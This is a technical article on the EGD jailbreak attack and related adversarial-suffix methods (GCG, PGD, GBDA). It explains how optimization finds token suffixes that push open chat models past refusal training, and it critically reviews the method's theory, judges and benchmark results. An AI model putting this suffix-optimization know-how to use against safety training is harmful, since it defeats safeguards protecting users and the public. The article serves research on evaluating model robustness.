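# The exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) jailbreak attack on language models

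## How suffix attacks search for tokens: GCG and continuous relaxations

The exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) attack is an algorithm for jailbreaking language models, which means getting them to answer requests their developers trained them to refuse. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues at Florida State University introduced it in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, a paper for the 2025 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. An extended preprint by the same four authors, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (August 2025), adds experiments on suffixes that work for many requests or carry over to other models.

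EGD searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) to place after a harmful request. In the EGD experiments, the suffix is 20 tokens long. Several earlier attacks look for much the same thing and differ mainly in how they search. EGD takes its formulation of the problem from one of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), and changes the update step.

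### The threat model and the target loss

The attacker has a copy of an open-weight chat model, such as Llama 2, and can run it and compute gradients through it, which researchers call white-box access. The attacker can change only the suffix, while the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the request), and the request itself stay fixed.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) adapted PGD to this task in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. They point out that such a method does not apply directly to assistants like ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights are private. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked closed models indirectly, by optimizing suffixes on open models and then trying them on the closed ones, with some success. This approach requires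 a suffix made of real tokens, because a public chat interface accepts nothing else.

To steer the search, the attacker picks the opening of a compliant reply, typically "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Write $x'$ for the system prompt and request, $\hat{x}$ for the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the chosen opening. The target loss is

$$F(\hat{x}) = -\log p(y \mid x', \hat{x}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y_t \mid x', \hat{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

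Each term of the loss covers one token of the opening, given everything before it, and a single forward pass computes all the terms. A loss of 3 means the model has about a 5 percent probability of beginning its reply with exactly this opening, and a loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 90 percent.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a harmful answer rather than a complete one. They reasoned that most requests have many possible answers, some of which the model is more likely to give than the one the attacker wrote, and that a full answer would tie the suffix to a single request. They also decided against a one-token target such as "Sure", because a suffix amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke" would make that a likely first word without producing anything harmful. A target that restates the request prevents this.

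These attacks assume that a model that has begun to comply will carry on, but this assumption often fails. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a suffix that gives Google's Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60 percent chance of starting with the affirmative phrase, after which the model completes the reply harmlessly. They call the target loss an inconsistent objective because a lower loss need not mean a more harmful reply. The same objection applies to EGD, which minimizes this loss, so optimizing it better does not necessarily make EGD a more effective jailbreak.

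### One-hot encodings and the simplex

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of length 20, far too many to try them all. With images, an attacker can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change of the input lowers the loss fastest, and adjust every pixel slightly in that direction. An attacker cannot adjust a token this way because tokens are discrete. Token number 501 is not a slightly altered version of token number 500, and there are no intermediate values between them.

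The way round this lies in the first operation inside the model, which replaces each token by its embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One can write that lookup as a multiplication. Encode the token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, holding a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else (a one-hot encoding), and multiply it by the table of embeddings. Out comes the right row of the table. But the multiplication works equally well for a vector that holds 0.7 in one place and 0.3 in another, and then the model receives a blend of two embeddings. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write the embedding of such a vector $\pi$ as

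$$\mathbf{e}(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j \, \mathbf{e}(j),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mathbf{e}(j)$ the embedding of token $j$.

A relaxed one-hot encoding is a vector of non-negative entries that sum to 1, so it is also a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The set of all such distributions is the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are the real tokens. A point on an edge mixes two tokens, and a point inside mixes all three. A relaxed suffix of 20 tokens is a table with 20 rows, each a point in a simplex with 32,000 corners. The loss is defined everywhere in that space, so the attacker can compute a gradient.

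### GCG: the gradient as a shortlist

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack by Zou and colleagues, uses this gradient but stays at the corners, so its suffix always consists of real tokens. Each step works as follows.

A backward pass through the model computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot encoding of each suffix position. This gives one number for every token at every position, 640,000 numbers for a 20-token suffix on Llama 2. The number for token $v$ at position $i$ is the dot product

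$$g_{v,i} = \mathbf{e}_v^{\top} \, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} F,$$

which estimates how the loss would respond to placing $v$ there. The more negative the number, the more promising the swap. GCG keeps the best 256 tokens for each position as a shortlist, then draws 512 candidates from it. Each candidate is the current suffix with one randomly chosen position changed to a randomly chosen token from that position's shortlist. A forward pass computes the true loss of every candidate, and the one with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. In the original experiments this went on for 500 steps.

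The forward passes are necessary because the gradient gives only a linear approximation of the loss around the current embedding, and the replacement token's embedding may be far away. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which proposes a different ranking, also argues that a dot product mixes direction and distance, so a token with a distant embedding can score well even when the step to it is mostly perpendicular to the negative gradient.

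Studies disagree on how much the gradient contributes. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used *TROPT*, a framework for comparing token-search methods, to test a close variant of GCG that replaces the gradient with random numbers, and it ranked about level with GCG. But Geisler and colleagues found random swaps consistently worse than gradient-guided ones on Llama 3 8B. On either account, much of the attack's success comes from the exact testing of candidates, which also takes most of the compute. With 512 candidates per step, 500 steps require 256,000 forward evaluations for one suffix, and each step changes at most one token.

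### SoftPromptThreats and GBDA

A continuous attack can move all 20 positions at once. The most direct version forgets about tokens altogether. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, treat the suffix embeddings as free vectors and repeat the update

$$\mathbf{e}_{t+1} = \mathbf{e}_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla F(\mathbf{e}_t)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. Taking only the sign of the gradient means that every coordinate moves by the same amount, up or down. They tried five optimizers and found this one the most stable. They place no limit on how far the vectors may travel, and the vectors end up at points that correspond to no token.

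This is not a problem for Schwinn and colleagues' purpose, because someone who runs an open model on private hardware can feed it vectors directly. They argue that the safety of open models has to account for such a person. But nobody can type the vectors into a chat window. When Biswas and colleagues used this attack (under the name SoftPromptThreats) as a baseline for EGD, they added a final step that replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. The comparison therefore uses the method for something it was not designed to do.

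GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, stays closer to the vocabulary. Guo and colleagues devised it in 2021 to fool text classifiers, before anyone aimed such methods at chat models. It searches for a distribution over suffixes instead of one suffix. A table of unconstrained numbers $\Theta$ holds one row per position, and the softmax function turns each row into token probabilities. Ideally one would draw real tokens from these probabilities and adjust $\Theta$ to lower the average loss, but a random draw has no gradient. GBDA puts the Gumbel-softmax in its place:

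$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}.$$

The $g_{i,j}$ are random noise from a fixed distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. At high temperature, the output is a smooth blend of many tokens. As $T$ falls towards zero, the output approaches a one-hot vector, which represents a single sampled token. The expression has a gradient for any positive $T$, so ordinary gradient descent can optimize $\Theta$.

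After optimization, GBDA draws real suffixes from the learned probabilities and tests them until one works or it reaches its limit on attempts. Guo and colleagues warn that draws can fail even when the optimization has gone well, because the smooth loss only approximates the real one. Geisler and colleagues add that a low temperature makes each draw nearly one-hot, but nothing pushes the underlying distribution to settle on particular tokens, so it can stay spread out and give a different string with every draw.

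### PGD: step, project, discretize

PGD has long been a standard attack on image classifiers. In the version of Geisler and colleagues the relaxed encoding itself is the variable, with no softmax in between. Each round starts with an ordinary gradient step, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the current table. (In practice the Adam optimizer, which rescales steps using a running record of past gradients, sets their size.)

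After this step the rows are generally no longer probability distributions, because some entries may be negative and the sums may differ from 1. PGD therefore moves each row to the nearest point of the simplex in Euclidean distance. To do this, it subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every entry and sets any negative results to zero, with $\psi$ chosen so that the new row sums to 1. For example, if a three-token row is (0.9, 0.3, −0.1) after the gradient step, $\psi$ is 0.1 and the projected row is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Finding $\psi$ requires sorting the row for each position in each round.

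Exact zeros like the one in that example are typical, and they help the attacker because they discard unpromising tokens. On one sample prompt for the model Falcon 7B Instruct, Geisler and colleagues found that projection reduced the candidates from about 65,000 tokens per position to around 10.

Ten is still not one. A second projection therefore acts on how spread out each row is, as measured by

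$$S_2(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

a form of entropy also known as the Gini index. It equals 0 at a corner of the simplex and 0.9 for an even split among ten tokens. All rows with a given value lie on a sphere centred on the even mixture, and the entropy projection rescales the row's distance from that centre to reach the value the attacker has set. If the move pushes an entry below zero, PGD applies the simplex projection again. A single pass may miss the requested entropy, but repetition over many rounds gets there.

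PGD can also vary the length of the suffix. It gives each position a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and feeds the logarithm of that number into the model's attention layers, where tokens take in information from other tokens. A token with $m_i = 0$ has no effect on the rest of the text, and its influence grows as $m_i$ rises. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers along with the other variables. In their 2025 paper, Geisler and colleagues went back to a fixed length because varying it requires changes to each model's code. EGD also uses a fixed length.

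At the end of each round, PGD discretizes the suffix by taking the most probable token in each row. It then computes the target loss of this discrete suffix and stores the best suffix so far, which the attack eventually returns. If too many rounds pass without an improvement, the search restarts from the stored suffix.

Geisler and colleagues measured the effect of PGD's refinements on the model Vicuna 7B. The mean cross-entropy was 0.092 with neither the variable length nor the entropy projection, 0.085 with the variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors range from 0.009 to 0.014, so these differences could be noise. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's advantage over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

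### The relaxation gap

All the continuous methods face the same difficulty when they convert their result back to real tokens. No text can produce a blend of embeddings as input, so a low loss on the blend guarantees little about the tokens in it. Suppose each of the 20 rows puts 0.4 on one token and spreads the other 0.6 over several more. Taking the most probable token then discards more than half of the blend at every position. Methods that sample tokens can have trouble even when the rows are concentrated. If the leading token has probability 0.9 at every position, a random draw reproduces the full string of leading tokens only about 12% of the time.

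The relaxation gap is this difference between the loss of the relaxed suffix and the loss of its discretized version. It cannot inflate PGD's final result, because PGD scores only discrete suffixes, but it does waste search effort. Geisler and colleagues report that many rounds can pass before a better discrete suffix appears, and they judge effective discrete prompts to be much harder to find than relaxed ones.

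Other methods also optimize embeddings but try to shrink the gap. PEZ, a 2023 method for optimizing prompts, moves each vector to its nearest real token before computing the loss, then applies the resulting gradient to the original continuous vector. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Çakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) describes PEZ as a remedy for the "projection gap" but reports that it underperformed for jailbreaking. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the EGD paper, penalizes each vector for its squared distance from the average token embedding. Most real embeddings cluster near that average, so the penalty keeps the search near them.

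The relaxations performed poorly at first. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 produce exact harmful strings, GBDA finished with an average loss of 5.0 and PEZ with 4.5, against 0.3 for GCG. In 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that both still trailed the GCG family on newer models when all methods had the same compute limit. PGD did much better in its own authors' tests, but Biswas and colleagues write, without giving a figure, that the relaxation error was "still large" even with the entropy projection. They had to write their own version of PGD for their experiments because its authors had not released their code. To address the relaxation error in EGD, they added penalties on spread-out rows to the loss, alongside an update that multiplies probabilities instead of subtracting from them.

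## How the EGD attack works, step by step

EGD works on the same table as PGD (for Llama 2, 20 rows of 32,000 probabilities) and computes the gradient of the loss in the same way. It then multiplies where PGD subtracts. If $x$ is one row and $g$ is the gradient for that row, the new probability of token $j$ is

$$x_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{x_j \, e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_k x_k \, e^{-\eta g_k}},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A positive gradient means that more of this token would raise the loss, so its factor is below 1 and its probability tends to shrink. A negative gradient gives a factor above 1. Dividing by the sum makes the row add up to 1 again. No entry can turn negative, because an exponential is always positive.

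Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a gradient of (2, −1, 0) and $\eta = 0.5$:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| EGD: factor | 0.37 | 1.65 | 1 |
| EGD: probability times factor | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| EGD: after dividing by the sum | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| PGD: after the gradient step | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| PGD: after projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

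Both methods favour token B, but PGD removes token A, while EGD leaves it with a fifth of the probability. Ten EGD steps with the same gradient would reduce A's probability to about 0.0000005, but not to zero. EGD therefore never discards a token, and each row blends all 32,000 embeddings, most of them in tiny amounts.

### Where the update comes from

Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, introduced the update for a much simpler problem. A learner receives a list of numbers, predicts an outcome as their weighted sum, sees the true outcome and adjusts the weights. The adjustment should correct the latest error without throwing away what the learner already knows. Kivinen and Warmuth expressed this as a trade-off: from old weights $s$, choose new weights $w$ that approximately minimize

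$$d(w, s) + \eta \, L(w),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the latest example and $d$ measures how far the weights have moved. If $d$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the result is ordinary gradient descent. If $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i w_i \ln(w_i/s_i)$, the result is the exponentiated gradient update.

The multiplicative version has the advantage when few of the inputs matter. Suppose one input out of 32,000 determines the outcome exactly and every input is either 1 or −1. Kivinen and Warmuth's bounds on the total squared error are then 32,000 for gradient descent and about 22 for a variant of exponentiated gradient that also allows negative weights. When all inputs matter equally, gradient descent can have the better bound. A suffix position resembles the case with one relevant input, since the attacker wants one token out of 32,000, but the bounds are only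 a reason to try EGD, because they apply to linear predictors with squared error and a language model's loss is very different.

Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$\log x_j^{\text{new}} = \log x_j - \eta g_j - \log z,$$

where $z$ is the sum in the denominator. EGD thus subtracts the gradient after all, only from log-probabilities. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives this as a case of mirror descent, a family of algorithms that translate a point into other coordinates, take the gradient step there and translate back. Negative entropy as the underlying function gives logarithmic coordinates and EGD. Half the squared Euclidean norm gives projected gradient descent. Without their refinements, then, EGD and PGD are one algorithm with two measures of distance. (GBDA also adjusts log-weights, but its gradient passes through the softmax, which slows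 down tokens with low probability.)

### "No projection" and "Bregman projection"

In the EGD paper, Biswas and colleagues describe the same operation in two ways. In the abstract, they call the method exponentiated gradient descent with Bregman projection. In the discussion, they write that it satisfies the constraints "without requiring any projection technique to enforce them".

A Bregman projection moves a point to the nearest allowed point, with a divergence such as KL in place of ordinary distance. Here the allowed tables $Y$ are those whose rows each sum to 1, and the projection of a table $X$ minimizes

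$$\mathrm{KL}(Y \mid X) = \sum_{i,j} Y_{ij}\left(\log\frac{Y_{ij}}{X_{ij}} - 1\right).$$

At the minimum, $\log(Y_{ij}/X_{ij})$ must be the same for every token in a row, or shifting a little probability from one token to another would lower the KL divergence. So the projection multiplies the whole row by one number, which must be 1 divided by the old sum for the row to sum to 1. The EGD update already includes this division. Its normalization is therefore a projection under KL divergence, and EGD needs no other projection step.

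PGD has to sort each row to find its projection, while EGD only has to sum the row. Either operation takes little compute compared with a backward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters.

### The version used in the experiments

The attack starts from 20 random rows. In each epoch, the algorithm computes the gradient and updates the whole table once with the multiplicative step. It then discretizes and scores the result and keeps the best real suffix, as PGD does, but the published version of EGD never restarts the search from that suffix.

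The experiments did not feed the raw gradient into the exponent. Biswas and colleagues combined EGD with Adam, following Li and colleagues' 2022 work on dividing money among investments, another problem where the variables are shares that sum to 1. Adam keeps a running average $s$ of the gradient and a running average $q$ of its square, entry by entry:

$$s \leftarrow 0.9\,s + 0.1\,g, \qquad q \leftarrow 0.999\,q + 0.001\,g^2.$$

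After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero (marked with a hat), the update becomes

$$x_j^{\text{new}} \propto x_j \exp\left(-\eta\,\frac{\hat{s}_j}{\epsilon + \sqrt{\hat{q}_j}}\right),$$

with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. When an entry of the gradient keeps its sign and roughly its size, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, whether the gradient is 2 or 0.02. Entries well below $10^{-4}$ have less effect, because $\epsilon$ then dominates the denominator.

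Adam can change the direction of a step as well as its size. In the three-token example, the first step would use about (1, −1, 0) instead of (2, −1, 0) and lead to (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). Plain EGD also responds only to differences between the entries of a gradient, a property the Adam version loses. If every entry rises by 3, so that the gradient is (5, 2, 3), plain EGD takes the same step as before because the common factor cancels in the division. Adam turns (5, 2, 3) into (1, 1, 1) at the first step, so the row does not move. Biswas and colleagues do not compare the two versions, so it is unclear how much of the attack's performance comes from the multiplicative update and how much from Adam.

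The scaling makes it easy to estimate how long a row takes to concentrate. Suppose every token in the row starts with a probability near 1/32,000. For one token to reach half the probability, its ratio to the typical other token must grow about 32,000-fold, and the natural logarithm of 32,000 is 10.4. If the favoured token has a scaled gradient of −1 throughout and the others have +1, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.2 per step and reaches 10.4 in 52 steps. If the others stay around 0, it grows by 0.1 per step and takes 104 steps. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes another 11 steps in the first case and 22 in the second.

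Each step can change the probabilities only slightly. A lemma in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), a paper that uses the same multiplicative rule, shows that the total change in a row's probabilities is at most the largest change in any log-weight. With scaled gradients between −1 and 1, this limit is 0.1 per step, so at most 5 percentage points of probability move between tokens.

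These estimates fit the reported curves. Biswas and colleagues plot the median loss over 50 requests, and it falls close to zero within 200 epochs on all five models and all four datasets they tried. That many epochs leaves time for gradients to change sign and for ties to break between tokens that share a scaled gradient of −1. The paper does not specify whether the curves show the loss of the relaxed suffix or of its discretized version. Given the relaxation gap, a loss near zero for the discretized suffix would be a much stronger result.

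### The two regularizers

Because EGD never reaches exact zeros by itself, Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss that are meant to sharpen the rows:

$$F(X) - \tau H(X) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{X} \mid X).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the table, and $\tilde{X}$ is its discretized version, with a 1 at the most probable token of each row. The weight $\tau$ grows exponentially from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ over the run.

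The formula does not do quite what it is meant to do. The attack minimizes the whole expression, and entropy enters with a minus sign, so the entropy term rewards rows for being spread out. Only the KL term favours sharp rows. For a single row whose largest probability is $p_{\max}$, it equals $-\log p_{\max} - 1$. The quantity $-\log p_{\max}$ is known as the min-entropy. The entropy $H$ as defined in the paper is the usual Shannon entropy plus 1 for each row, so the two terms together add

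$$\tau\left(\text{min-entropy} - \text{Shannon entropy} - 2\right)$$

per row. Both entropies equal $\log 32{,}000$ for a perfectly even row and 0 for a one-hot row, and the difference vanishes in both cases. In between, the Shannon entropy is never the smaller of the two, and it is usually larger. For rows with one leading token and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 31,999, the values are:

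| Probability of the leading token | Min-entropy | Shannon entropy | Added loss, divided by $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32,000 | 10.37 | 10.37 | −2.00 |
| 0.12 | 2.12 | 9.50 | −9.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.88 | −7.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.36 | −3.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |

The added loss is lowest when the leading token has about 12 percent of the probability. Below that level the two terms sharpen the row, and above it they flatten it. If only two tokens share the row, the loss is lowest at a split of about 78 to 22. In both cases, the added loss is no lower for a one-hot row than for a completely even one.

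At the largest $\tau$, the best and worst values in the table differ by about 0.15 over all 20 rows, which is small compared with a typical starting loss. But Adam rescales each entry of the gradient by its own recent size, so even a weak regularizer can determine the direction of a full-sized step where the target loss has almost no gradient.

The two EGD papers describe the entropy term differently. The conference paper says that both terms promote sparsity, meaning that each row is concentrated on a few tokens. In the method section of the extended preprint, Biswas and colleagues write that the entropy term "encourages smoother distributions", which matches the formula, but in the ablation section they again say that both terms encourage sparsity.

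The ablation does show sharper rows. On Llama 2, with 50 requests from AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG), the average peak probability at each suffix position was clearly higher with the regularizers than without. But the experiment removed both terms together, so it cannot separate their effects. The KL term may have outweighed the entropy term, particularly early on, when the KL term's pull towards the leading token is strongest. The code may also use the opposite sign from the printed formula. Biswas and colleagues do not report attack success rates without the regularizers, so their experiments do not show whether sharper rows produced better suffixes.

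### What the convergence theorem covers

Both papers include a theorem on plain EGD. It assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz continuous gradient, meaning the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Biswas and colleagues state that, under this assumption, the update converges to a critical point of the loss for small enough learning rates. They define a critical point as "a point of zero gradient".

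That definition cannot be right for a search confined to the simplex. *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* (Chen, Li and So, 2024) gives a two-token problem in which the goal is to minimize $-x_1$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, with neither variable negative. The gradient is (−1, 0) everywhere. EGD correctly moves towards the minimum at (1, 0), where the gradient is still (−1, 0).

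The appropriate test is the KKT conditions, which are optimality conditions for constrained problems. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2018) state them for tables whose rows are probability distributions in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm*. For a loss to be minimized, the conditions require all tokens with positive probability in a row to have the same gradient entry, and no token with zero probability to have a lower one. When they hold, shifting a small amount of probability between tokens in a row does not reduce the loss to first order.

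The proof also has a gap, because it relies on a result that does not apply to EGD. Biswas and colleagues rewrite EGD as a special case of the forward-backward algorithm and cite the convergence proof in *An inertial forward-backward algorithm* by Boţ, Csetnek and László (2014). That proof allows non-Euclidean measures of distance, but the function that generates the distance must be defined on the whole space and have a Lipschitz continuous gradient. EGD uses $\sum_j x_j \log x_j$, which is undefined for negative numbers and has the gradient $1 + \log x_j$, which falls to minus infinity as $x_j$ approaches zero. The cited result also requires a regularity condition, the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, that the EGD theorem does not mention. Even where the cited result does apply, the limit is a critical point of the loss combined with the constraints, and the gradient of the loss need not be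 zero there.

None of this proves that EGD fails to converge, but the missing condition matters. Chen and colleagues show that entropy-based updates can stay near a wrong corner of the simplex for any given number of steps, and that this cannot happen when the function has a Lipschitz continuous gradient. In their two-token problem, suppose that $x_1$ starts at one in a million and the step size is 0.1. The ratio of $x_1$ to $x_2$ grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ per step, so $x_1$ needs 138 steps to reach one half. They also construct a nonconvex problem in which the update starts well inside the allowed region, drifts towards a bad boundary point and stays there for a long time, while the Euclidean method moves quickly towards the best solution. In the attack, a row that settles on a poor token early may therefore use up much of the run before it moves to a better one. PGD can raise a token's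 weight from zero in a single step if the gradient is strong enough in that direction.

Panageas and colleagues come closer to a usable guarantee. They study a multiplicative update that, when minimizing a loss, replaces the factor $e^{-\eta g_j}$ with $1 - \eta g_j$, which is nearly the same for small steps. With small enough fixed steps, the starting points from which this update converges to a point that violates the optimality conditions form a set of measure zero. However, their convergence proof covers ratios of polynomials with isolated stationary points, and a language model's loss is not such a function.

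Biswas and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover models with non-smooth components, such as ReLU, or EGD with Adam. Their experiments used Adam, so the theorem applies to none of the reported runs. The regularizers would be another obstacle, because the gradient of the entropy term is unbounded near zero.

Even if the relaxed suffix converged, that would not guarantee a low loss for the discretized one. A row split evenly between two tokens can satisfy every optimality condition, yet choosing either token alone can still give a high loss. The attack scores a real suffix in every epoch and returns the best one it has found, but that suffix may still work poorly.

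## What the paper measured, and how far the numbers carry

Biswas and colleagues ran EGD against five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5, Falcon, MPT and Mistral v0.3. The first four came out in 2023 and Mistral v0.3 in 2024, so all five are several generations old by late 2026. For each model, the researchers took the first 50 requests from each of four public collections (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct) and searched for a separate suffix for each request, which makes 200 attempts per model and 1,000 per attack. The models replied using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

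The paper compares EGD with GCG, PGD and SoftPromptThreats. Every attack had the same number of epochs and ran on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

Many of the requests are not especially dangerous. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, drew 20 requests at random from AdvBench and 20 from MaliciousInstruct and tried to answer them with a short Google search. They succeeded for 50 percent of those from AdvBench and 55 percent of those from MaliciousInstruct. A successful jailbreak in the EGD experiments means that the model did something its developers wanted it to refuse, but it does not necessarily give an attacker new abilities.

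### The two judges

Two other language models judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the reply harmful. Llama 3 8B gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply carried out the request, following instructions adapted from HarmBench. These instructions exclude replies that merely discuss the request but count clear attempts to carry it out, even if they are incomplete or contain errors. Beaver-7b-v1.0-cost scored each reply's harmfulness, with any score above 0 meaning harmful. Biswas and colleagues raised this threshold to 5 and, in the conference paper, also reported results at 10. Chacko and colleagues had used the same judges and thresholds in their earlier paper on regularized relaxation, choosing 5 and 10 based on their own observations of the replies.

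Requiring the judges to agree should reduce false alarms, but Biswas and colleagues don't report checking them against human ratings. Using HarmBench's instructions doesn't guarantee HarmBench's accuracy, because Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 13B model to act as their judge. They found that many earlier classifiers failed on simple but unusual cases, such as random harmless paragraphs or harmful replies to a different request.

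### The success rates

At the threshold of 5, the attack success rates over all four collections were as follows, in percent:

| Model | EGD | GCG | PGD | SoftPromptThreats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna | 31.5 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 60.0 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Falcon | 50.5 | 47.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| MPT | 45.5 | 43.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 |
| Successes out of 1,000 | 416 | 358 | 267 | 190 |

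EGD has the highest rate on every model. It also beats GCG in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and collection.

At the stricter threshold of 10, EGD's lead over GCG shrinks from 58 successes to 34. EGD has 361 successes, GCG 327, PGD 211 and SoftPromptThreats 147. On MPT, GCG moves ahead of EGD, 42.0 percent to 39.0, mostly because EGD drops from 28 successes to 21 on MaliciousInstruct while GCG drops only from 30 to 29. A larger share of EGD's successes than of GCG's were therefore borderline by the Beaver score. In the extended preprint, Biswas and colleagues report only the results at a threshold of 5.

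### How much of the lead could be chance

With 200 requests per model, a few lucky or unlucky requests can shift a success rate noticeably. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of two attacks and one treats their results as independent samples of $n$ requests, the 95 percent margin for the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For Llama 2, this gives a lead of 7 percentage points over GCG, give or take about 7. The full set of leads, in percentage points, is:

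| Model | EGD's lead over GCG at threshold 5 | EGD's lead over GCG at threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7.0 ± 7 | 4.5 ± 6 |
| Vicuna | 6.0 ± 9 | 4.5 ± 8 |
| Mistral | 10.5 ± 10 | 9.5 ± 10 |
| Falcon | 3.0 ± 10 | 1.5 ± 10 |
| MPT | 2.5 ± 10 | −3.0 ± 10 |
| All five | 5.8 ± 4 | 3.4 ± 4 |

The lead exceeds its margin only on Mistral at the lower threshold, and only barely there. Over all five models, the lead is probably real at the threshold of 5 but could be chance at 10. The margins for the combined figures are less certain than they look, because every model was tested on the same 200 requests. EGD's advantage over the PGD baseline is much clearer. It is 12 to 25.5 points on four of the models, well outside the margins, and is negligible only on Vicuna.

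A paired test such as McNemar's would use the data better, because both attacks faced the same requests and some requests are easy for any attack. McNemar's test looks only at the requests on which exactly one attack succeeded, and checks whether the split between the two attacks differs from 50/50 by more than chance would explain. Running it requires knowing which requests each attack succeeded on, but the published table gives only totals.

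On Llama 2, EGD succeeded 41 times and GCG 27 times, but the published counts don't show how many requests both attacks succeeded on, which could change the verdict. If EGD succeeded on all 27 requests where GCG succeeded, the disagreements split 14 to 0, and coin flips would produce a split that uneven about once in 8,000 tries. If the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, the disagreements split 41 to 27, and coin flips would be at least that uneven more than 10 percent of the time.

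The results also vary with the random starting point in EGD and PGD and the random choice of candidates in GCG. Repeated runs would show by how much, but Biswas and colleagues report none.

### Equal epochs are not equal compute

An epoch means very different amounts of work for different attacks. One can compare them by counting forward passes, since a backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes. (It costs less if the code skips the gradients for the model's weights, which an attack does not need.) Each attack needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. GCG then tests 512 candidate suffixes, while PGD and EGD score one discretized suffix:

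| | GCG | PGD | EGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the gradient | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scoring real suffixes | 512 | 1 | 1 |
| Total per epoch | 515 | 4 | 4 |
| Total for 250 epochs | 128,750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The conference paper does not give the number of epochs, but it was probably 250. Chacko and colleagues used 250 steps for all methods in their earlier paper, and all 120 of their counts for GCG, PGD and SoftPromptThreats, across both thresholds, match those in the EGD paper. Two of these attacks involve random choices, so new runs would not have reproduced every number, and the EGD paper must have reused the earlier results.

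GCG therefore had about 129 times as much compute as EGD, so comparing them at equal epochs favours GCG in this respect. With the compute of a full EGD run, GCG would complete only about two steps and could change at most two of its 20 tokens. EGD could use GCG's compute to run 128 times from different random starting points and keep the best result. But Zou and colleagues gave GCG twice as many steps as the 250 used here, so the experiment compares an attack that needs little compute with a shortened version of one that needs much more. Benchmarks from 2026 avoid this by fixing the compute instead of the number of steps.

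Counting steps is still common. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) propose discounting each success by the number of additional calls to the attacked model. But they count each GCG iteration as one step, even though it evaluates many candidates. Their discount lowers GCG's scores by only 7 to 8.7 percentage points.

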